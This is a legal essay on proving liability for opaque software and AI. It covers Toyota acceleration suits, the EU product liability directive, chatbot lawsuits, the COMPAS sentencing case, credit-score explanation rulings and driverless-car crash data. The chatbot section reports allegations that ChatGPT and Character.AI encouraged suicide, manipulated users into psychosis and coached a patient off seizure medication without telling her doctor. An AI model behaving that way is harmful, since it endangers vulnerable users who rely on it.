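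The litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars shows what can happen after a thorough inspection. In August 2009 a Lexus, made by Toyota, sped out of control near San Diego, killing all four people in it. An ill-fitting floor mat had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010 over floor mats and pedals that could stick. Many drivers suspected the electronics instead, because in these cars a computer rather than a cable connected the pedal to the throttle.

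The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, asked NASA engineers to investigate. They examined the circuits, exposed cars to strong electromagnetic fields and analysed more than 280,000 lines of software. In February 2011 the regulator announced that NASA had found no electronic fault that could open the throttle far enough to cause dangerous high-speed acceleration. The regulator had also examined 58 cars whose drivers reported sudden acceleration, and concluded that most of the drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal.

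NASA's engineers looked for a cause for ten months and did not find one. They wrote that this lack of proof did not clear Toyota's system, and that no reasonable amount of analysis or testing could prove such complex software free of errors.

Lawyers for injured drivers then obtained their own access to the code. Michael Barr, an expert on the software inside machines, studied it under tight security for well over a year. He reported that corrupting a small piece of memory could shut down a task that controlled the throttle and also ran several of the safety checks meant to catch throttle faults. In tests on a Camry, deliberately shutting down this task could leave the throttle open. Barr also testified that NASA had wrongly believed the 2005 Camry's memory was protected against such errors. His review established that the software could leave the throttle open, but not that this had happened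 to any particular driver, since the failure would leave no trace once someone restarted the car.

An Oklahoma jury heard this evidence in October 2013, in the trial of *Bookout v. Toyota*. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had sped down a motorway exit in 2007 and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota said Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal, but long skid marks suggested that she had braked. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. The parties settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. The verdict shows that evidence about the 2005 Camry's software, combined with evidence about one crash, persuaded one jury. The jurors did not have to identify the error responsible, and nobody appealed. Two weeks earlier, a Los Angeles jury had cleared Toyota in another fatal Camry crash, where the main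 dispute was about the car's lack of a system that lets the brake override the accelerator.

That same month a federal judge in California ruled on the case of Ida St. John, an 83-year-old whose 2005 Camry had crashed in Georgia in 2009. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, reports that Judge James Selna dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligence but let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go to trial. St. John's experts could not identify the precise software error that had caused the crash, but Selna thought there was enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in favour of her grandson, who had continued the case after her death. In December Toyota and the plaintiffs' lawyers opened talks to settle hundreds of such cases, including those before Selna.

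These cars and their code were available for inspection in every way that mattered to the Third Circuit, and some of the best software engineers in the country had inspected them. The engineers found plausible ways the system could fail but could not link any of them to an accident. If Selna had required the plaintiff to identify the exact error because the product still existed, the plaintiff would have been worse off after years of diligent inspection than if the car had burned.

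### European presumptions

The European Union has set rules in advance for cases where proof is too difficult. Its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable, even without fault, if its product is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the old law, although the law firm Jones Day notes that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring them under the new rules.

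A claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. But once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must be able to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read the documents. It can also require the company to present technical evidence in an easily understood form. For a car like Coates's, that could mean explaining the old fault codes, if the manufacturer knew what they meant.

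The directive then lists situations in which the court must presume part of the claimant's case:

| What the court finds | What it presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link |
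| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

Section 3 allows a jury to infer a defect, whereas these rules require the court to presume one unless the company rebuts that presumption. The rule about obvious malfunctions is the closest European equivalent of the American theory. The official example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and the rule applies whether or not the bottle's fragments survive.

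The rule on excessive difficulty goes furthest in treating opacity as a reason to help the claimant. The directive's introductory recitals, which guide courts in applying it, mention machine learning as a complex technology and give the example of a causal link that could be proved only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". A claimant who argues that proof is too difficult does not have to explain the system's characteristics or how they cause the difficulty, because that would require the understanding the claimant lacks.

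The claimant still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. That standard would be little help in an American civil court, where claimants ordinarily only have to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Judges in many European countries expect a high degree of probability, so the standard changes more there. Jones Day reports that Sweden's draft law treats the presumptions as a "de facto" reversal of the burden of proof, although the directive's drafters wrote that they wanted to avoid one.

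National courts will have to decide much of what the rules mean. The directive defines neither "obvious malfunction" nor "excessive difficulty". Its recital on malfunctions refers to cases where a defect is undisputed, and Ford would certainly have disputed one. Sweden's draft appears to allow the presumption even when the defect is disputed, so the same accident might lead to different results in different countries. According to Jones Day, only Hungary had passed its national law by June 2026, six months before the deadline.

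The company also has defences. Coates would have lost under the directive whether or not the module was defective, because the right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product reaches the market. With a newer car, the manufacturer could still avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the car reached the market, for example during a repair. A company that controls its software after sale cannot use this defence for a defect in that software. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers therefore lacks one of the strongest arguments Ford had.

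A developer might instead argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time. This defence depends on whether anyone could discover the defect, so it isn't enough that nobody fully understands the system. Testing can reveal that a chatbot gives dangerous advice even if nobody can explain why. Under another recital, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. It is unsettled how this recital fits with the defence, which countries may drop. Finland's draft law drops it, while Germany's and Sweden's keep it.

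Britain is considering similar changes. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission opened a consultation on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the British law on defective products. Its *Product liability* page lists provisional proposals, including treating software and AI as products, a rebuttable presumption of defect, and a way to share the risk between the parties when there are "exceptional evidential difficulties". Responses are due by 14 January 2027, and a final report is due in late 2027. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) points out that British law stays the same until Parliament acts.

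### Chatbots in court

Lawyers in the United States are applying product law to chatbots without new legislation. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the app was a service. Section 3 applies only to products, and someone harmed by a service generally has to prove negligence.

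On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the case proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she rejected only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. Moody's, in a commentary for insurers, says she treated the app as a product because Garcia's complaint concerned its features, such as the lack of age checks and of a way to report problems, and not the ideas in the conversations. She also declined to dismiss the case on the ground that the chatbot's messages were constitutionally protected speech. Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly supplied the underlying language model, which could make it liable as the manufacturer of a defective component.

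At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death. The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle on confidential terms, so no jury considered those questions.

Garcia's lawyers had chosen defects they could prove without understanding a neural network. Anyone can check whether an app asks for a user's age. Claims about what the model itself wrote are harder to bring, but many newer cases make them. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had compressed months of planned safety checks into a week. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports three more suits in October 2026. One concerns the death of a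 15-year-old, and the plaintiffs in the other two allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused their psychosis.

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, also sued OpenAI that month. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day schedule for stopping her seizure medicine and advised her not to tell her doctor. Their lawyers rely on OpenAI's Model Spec, the published rulebook for its models. In it, OpenAI did not let users override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but gave its guidance on medical advice less weight. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the protection Wan needed. OpenAI called her death heartbreaking and said the model she used is no longer available. It had not yet responded in court.

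OpenAI also disputes that product law applies. Survivors and families of victims have sued the company over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November the company asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

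If a court treats a chatbot as a product, the conditions of section 3 apply to it very differently than to a car. A model's numerical settings, or weights, don't wear out, and no mechanic has altered them. The company controls the system throughout, so the objection that defeated Coates, given her evidence, largely doesn't apply. There is usually also a complete record of the conversation, whereas Coates's module recorded nothing.

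It is much harder to decide whether a harmful reply is the kind of event that "ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect". People know roughly how airbags should behave, but they don't agree on what a chatbot should say to someone in distress who has hidden how ill they are. The malfunction theory helps prove only the defect, so a plaintiff must still show that the chatbot's messages caused the harm. In a suicide case, the developer is likely to point to other possible causes in the person's life.

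### Is every harmful reply a malfunction?

Many scholars think that the opacity of AI will usually make it impossible to prove negligence or a defect, and that companies selling AI should therefore be strictly liable for the harm it does. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University who leads the American Law Institute's work on civil liability for AI, argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that the theory behind this conclusion is biased towards strict liability. In July 2026 he argued that the institute's own definition of a malfunction may already impose something close to strict liability by accident.

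On one reading of the 1998 Restatement, a malfunction is a departure from what the manufacturer plainly intended. An airbag, for example, is intended to fire under certain physical conditions. If it fires exactly as the designers specified and still hurts a passenger, it has not malfunctioned. The passenger has to prove that the design was defective, usually by identifying a better one.

AI developers often state a safety goal as an outcome, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Any crash or harmful message then departs from what the developer intended and counts as a malfunction. The company is strictly liable for it, however carefully it designed the system and even if nobody could have prevented the failure. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". If a filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous replies, the one that gets through is a malfunction because the filter was meant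 to stop it, whereas a rival that never built a filter could say that its chatbot worked as designed.

The rival might still be liable, since a victim could argue that a design without a filter was defective. But proving a design defect usually takes more evidence, so Geistfeld's worry about incentives is reasonable. His premise is more open to dispute. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan thinks that a chatbot's failures probably are not manufacturing defects, because courts generally understand these as flaws in a particular unit. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a harmful reply does not show that one copy differs from the rest. A court that took this view would treat the failure as a design question, and the perfection tax would not arise. The Wan family's use of the Model Spec also fits this approach, since their main complaint is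 that OpenAI chose too weak a rule.

Geistfeld proposes returning to a test from 1965, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than consumers expect. Adequately warned consumers do not expect a chatbot to be perfect, so a single harmful reply would not be enough to prove a defect. This would make warnings very important, and writing a warning costs a company less than improving its product. European law avoids this difficulty by basing its test on what the public is entitled to expect. A company there cannot make an otherwise defective product safe by listing its dangers.

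Ramakrishnan wants courts to infer negligence from the most serious failures. He thinks a plaintiff should be able to put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if, for example, a model encourages a user to commit suicide or does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Such a clear failure suggests that the developer either missed a serious danger it should have found, or knew of the danger and released the model anyway. A judge could go further and require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

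His proposal returns the law to the inference drawn from Byrne's barrel, but that inference is weaker for a product with so many users. Suppose one warehouse in ten is careless, and careless warehouses drop barrels 100 times as often as careful ones. If drops are so rare that most warehouses never have one, about 92 per cent of the warehouses that do will be careless. The inference works because a careful warehouse will probably never drop a barrel.

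A popular chatbot has too many users for that to hold. OpenAI has said that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. If a careful developer's model gave a disastrous reply to one in 100 million of those users, there would be three victims a week. If a careless developer's model did so to one in a million, there would be 300. Both developers would soon face lawsuits, and a single victim's case would look much the same against either one. The court would learn far more from the number of similar failures, which only the developer may know. A plaintiff therefore needs the developer's incident records, much as the sub-postmasters needed Fujitsu's error log.

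Ramakrishnan's strongest argument for the inference is that even plaintiffs with plenty of evidence may struggle to find an expert who can interpret it for a jury. Many specialists used to work for the leading AI companies and may still own shares in them, and independent testers depend on those companies for access to their models. He acknowledges that the inference could give plaintiffs less reason to uncover carelessness, since they would not need to prove it. Like Rane, he worries that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers, and he concludes that tort law cannot replace regulation before release.

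### What it means to inspect a neural network

If other courts follow *Coates*, a plaintiff relying on the malfunction theory may have to show that the chatbot was unavailable for inspection. At first this looks easy, because users never possess a model that runs on the developer's computers. If a plaintiff's request for access failed, or the developer deleted the version she used, she has lost the best evidence through no fault of her own.

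But if the judge orders the developer to provide a copy of the model, the plaintiff can examine every weight, and the developer's lawyers can argue that she must find the defect. Interpretability is still so incomplete that the developer's own engineers might be unable to find it. By complying with the order, the developer would have taken away the plaintiff's right to rely on the malfunction without giving her a usable substitute.

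The Third Circuit refused to treat a product's failure to reveal evidence as destruction of that evidence, because Coates had other places to look. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases often do too. An expert can load a saved copy of the model with its original instructions, enter the conversation up to the harmful message, and let the model reply a thousand times. The expert can then add a safety filter that the developer already had and repeat the experiment. If the model gave a dangerous reply 40 times before the filter was added and twice after, the plaintiff would have good evidence that a safer design was available, without anyone having to explain the model's weights.

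Experiments like this support Abraham and Sharkey's argument in *Untangling AI Liability* that courts can deal with most black-box problems by using standards that depend on outcomes and on whether a company behaved reasonably. The experiments also suggest that replaying the conversation is a sensible equivalent of taking the module apart. A plaintiff who has a working copy of the model and can afford an expert should usually have to try this before asking a jury to infer a defect.

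Replaying a conversation works best for a single bad answer, such as one recommending a dangerous dose. It works much less well for plaintiffs who say that ChatGPT drew them into psychosis over several months. Each message they wrote depended on the reply before it. If the expert changes an early reply, nobody knows what the person would have written next, so the rest of the conversation no longer applies. The developer may also have updated the model several times during those months. Even if the developer kept the weights of every version, the plaintiff might have no practical way to prove a specific defect.

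European courts will be able to deal with this directly, because access to the evidence does not count against the claimant. She can obtain the model and the developer's records and show that proof is excessively difficult even with them. She then has to establish only that a defect was likely. An American judge could reach a similar result by following the reasoning in *Coates* more closely than its wording, and asking whether a diligent inspection could have supplied the missing evidence. A plaintiff who never tried to replay a conversation would then lose for the same reason as Coates. One who replayed it properly and still could not find the cause would be closer to Byrne, who could not have learned why the barrel fell by examining it.

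## Risk and credit scores: when a person is owed reasons

A court can make a manufacturer pay for a faulty airbag without learning why it fired. The law sometimes requires more when a system is used to judge a person. Someone sent to prison or refused credit may have a right to know why, and evidence that the system is usually accurate does not explain the decision in their case.

### Eric Loomis's risk score

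Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report that included scores from COMPAS, a program that uses an offender's criminal file and an interview to rate, from one to ten, the risk of reoffending before trial, in general and violently.

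Loomis scored high on all three. The judge told him that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", ruled out probation, and imposed consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and would not disclose how the program weighed the answers. Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and he could not check whether the score was accurate. He also objected that a score based on group statistics denied him an individualized sentence, and that the program considered his sex.

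In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. The vote was seven to none, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The judges noted that the report listed 21 questions and answers, including Loomis's 12 previous arrests. He could check those facts, and he had seen the same report as the sentencing judge.

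This covers the inputs but not what the program did with them. A defendant who agrees that he has 12 arrests still cannot tell whether the program gave them too much weight. The judges could not tell either. The two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men, and nobody could settle the question because the program's workings were secret. The court still approved the use of sex, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate.

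Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". At the hearing, the judges repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to submit a brief about the program's history and accuracy, but the court refused it over her objection.

### What the warnings ask of a judge

The ruling lets judges consider a COMPAS score but not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Nor may it be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with a score must also carry written warnings:

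- Northpointe has kept secret how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need regular adjustment as populations change.
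- Its makers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings learns that a score may be wrong, but not by how much. If a Black defendant scores eight, the judge cannot tell whether that is too high for this defendant, or whether six would be closer.

The judge may be wrong to adjust the score at all. The judgment cites an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

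Both findings can be true. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60 per cent of those rated high-risk reoffend and 30 per cent of the others do. A high rating then means the same thing in both groups. If the program rates 500 people in group A as high-risk and 200 in group B, it wrongly flags 200 of the 550 people in A who never reoffend, or 36 per cent. In B it wrongly flags 80 of 640, or 12.5 per cent. A judge who lowered everyone's score in group A would make those scores less accurate, but leaving them alone would keep the false alarm rates unequal. A judge who reads the warning learns of the problem but gets no guidance on which of these to do.

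The limits also leave the score with little effect on the sentence itself. A judge could impose the same sentence without a score that agrees with the other evidence, and is not allowed to follow a score that points to a harsher sentence than that evidence supports. The score is more useful for setting the terms of probation or diverting low-risk offenders from prison, which the ruling also allows.

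The judge who sentenced Loomis gave the risk assessment as one reason for ruling out probation. At a later hearing the judge said the sentence would have been exactly the same without it, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the score had received "little or no weight". The judge may well have been right, but the Supreme Court had no independent way to measure the score's effect.

### Three answers to a refused borrower

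A simple loan application shows what different kinds of explanation can do. Suppose a bank starts every applicant at 600 points, adds or subtracts points under four rules, and lends to anyone who reaches 620. A woman applies and scores 580.

| | Rule | Her points | Typical successful applicant | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +3 per €1,000 a year | 90 (€30,000) | 105 (€35,000) | 15 |
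| Credit history | +10 per year | 40 (4 years) | 90 (9 years) | 50 |
| Missed payments | −40 each | −80 (two) | 0 (none) | 80 |
| Share of credit limit in use | −1 per percentage point | −70 (70%) | −30 (30%) | 40 |
| Total, including the first 600 | | 580 | 765 | 185 |

The bank could tell her that its system's predictions about repayment are correct for nine out of ten borrowers. A regulator would want to know this before allowing the system, but it doesn't help her find out whether the system is wrong about her.

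The bank could also tell her the main factors in the decision, which were two missed payments and her short credit history. If one of those payments belonged to somebody else with the same name, she could spot the mistake. Without that mistake, she would have scored 620 and received the loan.

Or the bank could tell her what would have changed the result. If she had been using 30 per cent of her credit limit instead of 70 per cent, she would also have scored 620. This is the most practical advice, because she can pay off a credit card but cannot undo a missed payment. But if the bank told her nothing else, she might pay off the card and never discover the false record.

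A clerk can work out the last two answers from the table. If the bank used a neural network instead, it could still rerun her application with different figures to find changes that would have altered the result. Listing the main factors is harder, because the effect of one may depend on the others, and different ways of measuring their contributions can produce different lists.

### When a score counts as the decision

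In Europe, the dispute has partly been about who owes the explanation. A lender in Germany turned down a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of how it calculated scores. It refused to say which details it used or how it weighed them, because these were trade secrets. It also said it only supplied information and the lenders made the decisions.

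The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Where such decisions are allowed, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, would not have to explain it, and the bank would be unable to because it did not know how the score was calculated.

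Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that contains safeguards, or based on explicit consent. The person must be able to contest the decision and have a human intervene. The judges left the German court to decide whether German law gave SCHUFA the necessary authority, which that court seriously doubted.

The Wisconsin judges relied on one judge's account of one sentencing decision, while the Luxembourg judges relied on what usually happened to people with low scores. The usual outcome is better evidence of the score's influence, because an auditor can measure it without trusting anyone's account of their own reasoning. It is not conclusive, since a careful loan officer who ignored the score might refuse many of the same people. An auditor could check for this by looking at applicants with poor scores but otherwise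 strong files. The Luxembourg court did not say how often a bank must depart from a score before the score stops counting as the decision.

### Why a formula is not an explanation

The same court later decided what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the Viennese court that heard her case, the score the agency sent her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

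The Viennese court's expert thought CK should receive the data the agency had used, its mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list scores it had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The complexity of the system did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

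Under that suggestion, the lender would tell the refused borrower about her credit limit. A lender can do this even if nobody understands its neural network, so the ruling does not ban opaque models. The borrower can still find out about the false missed payment, because the GDPR gives people a separate right to see their own data and check that they are correct. But this kind of explanation is limited, because many different changes might have altered the result and the lender may choose which to mention. The advice may also no longer be right if the lender retrains the model before she applies again.

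CK's case also shows that an explanation can be easy to understand and still be wrong. The ruling requires the agency to explain what it "actually" did, and the agency would have to account for any difference between the result it gave CK and the one it gave the phone company. Somebody must be able to check the explanation, but the agency had relied on trade secrecy to avoid disclosing more. The judges held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. They also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when that would reveal a trade secret.

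A court that holds the formula can have an expert run it on the person's data and compare the result with the company's explanation. This would have answered many of the questions the Wisconsin judges asked the lawyers, without revealing the formula to Northpointe's competitors. The GDPR does not cover criminal sentencing, which comes under separate EU rules, but an American court could adopt the same procedure.

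### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give the specific principal reasons for turning someone down, so "your score was too low" is not enough. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, said the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In the loan example, the bank would have to mention the missed payments, but not how many points short the applicant was or how to make them up.

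The CFPB therefore told lenders that they may not use a complex algorithm, such as an AI model, if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). A drug company can sell a medicine whose label lists its mechanism as unknown, but a lender should not use a model whose refusals it cannot explain.

The agency has since reduced its oversight in other ways. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) cancelled 67 guidance documents because the agency no longer wanted to issue guidance as a general policy, not because their content was wrong. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it does not depend on guidance. In April 2026 the agency amended the regulation, with effect from 21 July. The law firm Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation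 B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes, and the duty to give reasons is not among them.

One of those changes removes a way of judging lenders by results. Under the old "effects test", a lender could be liable for a practice that disadvantaged a racial or other protected group if the practice had no adequate business justification or a less discriminatory alternative existed. Under the new rule, the applicant must prove that the lender intentionally treated people differently, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains. The agency argued that the Act, unlike laws such as the Fair Housing Act, does not allow claims based on effects. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. In Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, Brad Lipton, a former senior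 official at the agency, called it "an open invitation" to discriminate.

Giving applicants reasons is a poor substitute for the effects test. Suppose a model gives great weight to how long people have lived at their address, and this excludes many more Black applicants than white ones without making the predictions much better. The lender would accurately give each refused applicant the reason "time at current address". Only someone who compared thousands of decisions would see the pattern, and that person would now also have to prove intent, which, as Bathaee pointed out, is particularly hard when nobody wrote the rule. But a study of thousands of decisions would not have found the missed payment wrongly recorded against one borrower.

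### Is this a double standard?

Some people think the law should not demand explanations for machine decisions that people cannot reliably give for their own. The Economist made this argument in 2018, and that year the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people hold machines to too high a standard partly because they overestimate how transparent humans are. A bank manager who refused a loan forty years ago because the applicant seemed unreliable, for example, was no easier to examine than a neural network. The Wisconsin judges made a similar point when they defended research-based tools, writing that decisions about treatment and supervision had often been left to "a judge's intuition or a correctional officer's standard practice".

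This is a good argument against demanding a complete account of how a network works, since nobody demands a complete account of a judge's brain. It is a weaker argument against the duties that courts and legislators have imposed. Wisconsin's judges must explain their sentences, and a higher court can overturn a sentence that relied on an improper factor such as race. The EU court asked Dun & Bradstreet for a similar explanation and said that a formula would not be enough. The two sides are closer than they first appear, because Zerilli and colleagues also think that machine decisions should be justified in the same terms people use to justify their own.

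There are also reasons to expect more from a machine than from a person. An expert can rerun a credit application with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a sentencing hearing. And a borrower with a wrong SCHUFA score may face it at every bank that uses the score, whereas someone whom a bank manager unfairly dislikes can try another bank.

### Accurate but arbitrary

The legal scholar Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that power needs more than accuracy to be legitimate. Abiri uses the word in a sociological sense, meaning that people subject to power widely believe it is exercised rightfully. Research on courts and policing has found that people are more willing to accept a decision, even one that goes against them, if they receive reasons they can understand. When people cannot tell why a system acted, Abiri writes, "even accurate outcomes read as arbitrary".

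Where an organisation cannot explain every output individually, Abiri suggests it could instead publish stable principles for what its system will and will not do, send short letters of reasons when the consequences are serious, and give people a second review that responds to their objections.

This explains why a well-tested system can still provoke resistance. But legitimacy in this sense depends on what people believe, and a false explanation can be as persuasive as a true one. Scores that nobody explained would also count as legitimate if people came to trust them. The case for giving reasons is stronger when it also rests on what people can do with them, such as correct a record, challenge an improper factor or improve their next application.

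Sometimes the organisation could give reasons but prefers not to. Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, argues in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* that companies often present secrecy as if it were complexity. COMPAS supports this. Justice Abrahamson cited a study in which a model with just four variables (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS. A judge could understand a model like that, so the secrecy was probably not needed for accuracy.

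Companies also say that people would manipulate a system they understood. Cofone replies that this is a danger only if people can easily change what the system measures and would not improve by doing so. Someone who pays bills on time to raise a credit score has become a better borrower. Loomis could not have reduced his past arrests, though a defendant who knew how COMPAS weighed the interview might have lied about his friends.

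Cofone's main example is nH Predict, a program that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need nursing or rehabilitation. The company called it a support tool, but a news investigation found that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of its predictions. A Senate investigation found that the insurer's refusals of such care more than doubled after it introduced the program. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed.

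On those figures, fewer than 20 of every 10,000 refusals would reach an appeal. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the insurer's overall error rate was probably below 90%. But if even one in ten of the unappealed refusals was wrong, nearly 1,000 patients would have lost care they were entitled to, and no one would have corrected the error.

In March 2026 a federal court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal policies, training materials, staff performance records and details of how its AI review board worked. Cofone argues that the company could have disclosed its refusal and reversal rates years earlier without revealing any code. Those figures would have alerted a regulator, but a patient about to lose her care would have needed to know which fact about her had led the program to predict a quick recovery, so that her doctor could say whether it was true.

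## Driverless cars: judging safety from crash records

People who share a road with a driverless car mostly need to know how often it crashes, whereas someone refused credit needs to know what went wrong in her own case. Crashes are easier to count than the failures of almost any other AI system because police attend them, other drivers see them and insurers pay for them.

Waymo, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, has the largest American fleet of driverless cars, which it runs as taxis. The cars use neural networks to recognise what is around them and predict what it will do, so an inspector could not work out how a car would behave by reading its code.

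### Federal and state oversight

No US agency approves the safety of a new car model before it goes on sale. The manufacturer itself certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, which cover parts such as brakes and airbags but include very little about how software should drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly acts afterwards. It can investigate a suspected defect and order a recall, which for driving software usually means sending every car an update. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that the agency could establish a defect from a record of failures, even if nobody had identified the engineering cause.

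Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is engaged or within 30 seconds afterward. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that the companies do not have to report their mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates.

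States decide who may operate on their roads. In California, a company needs permits from the motor vehicle department to test cars with a safety driver, to test them without one and to open a service to the public. The utilities commission must also authorise paid rides. Either agency can suspend a company.

### How many miles are enough?

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Americans were then dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, the rule of three used in drug trials puts the upper limit on its death rate at about 3/*n*. Setting that equal to the human rate gives

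*n* ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would require data on about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Google's whole fleet at the time was 55 cars, which had covered 1.3 million miles.

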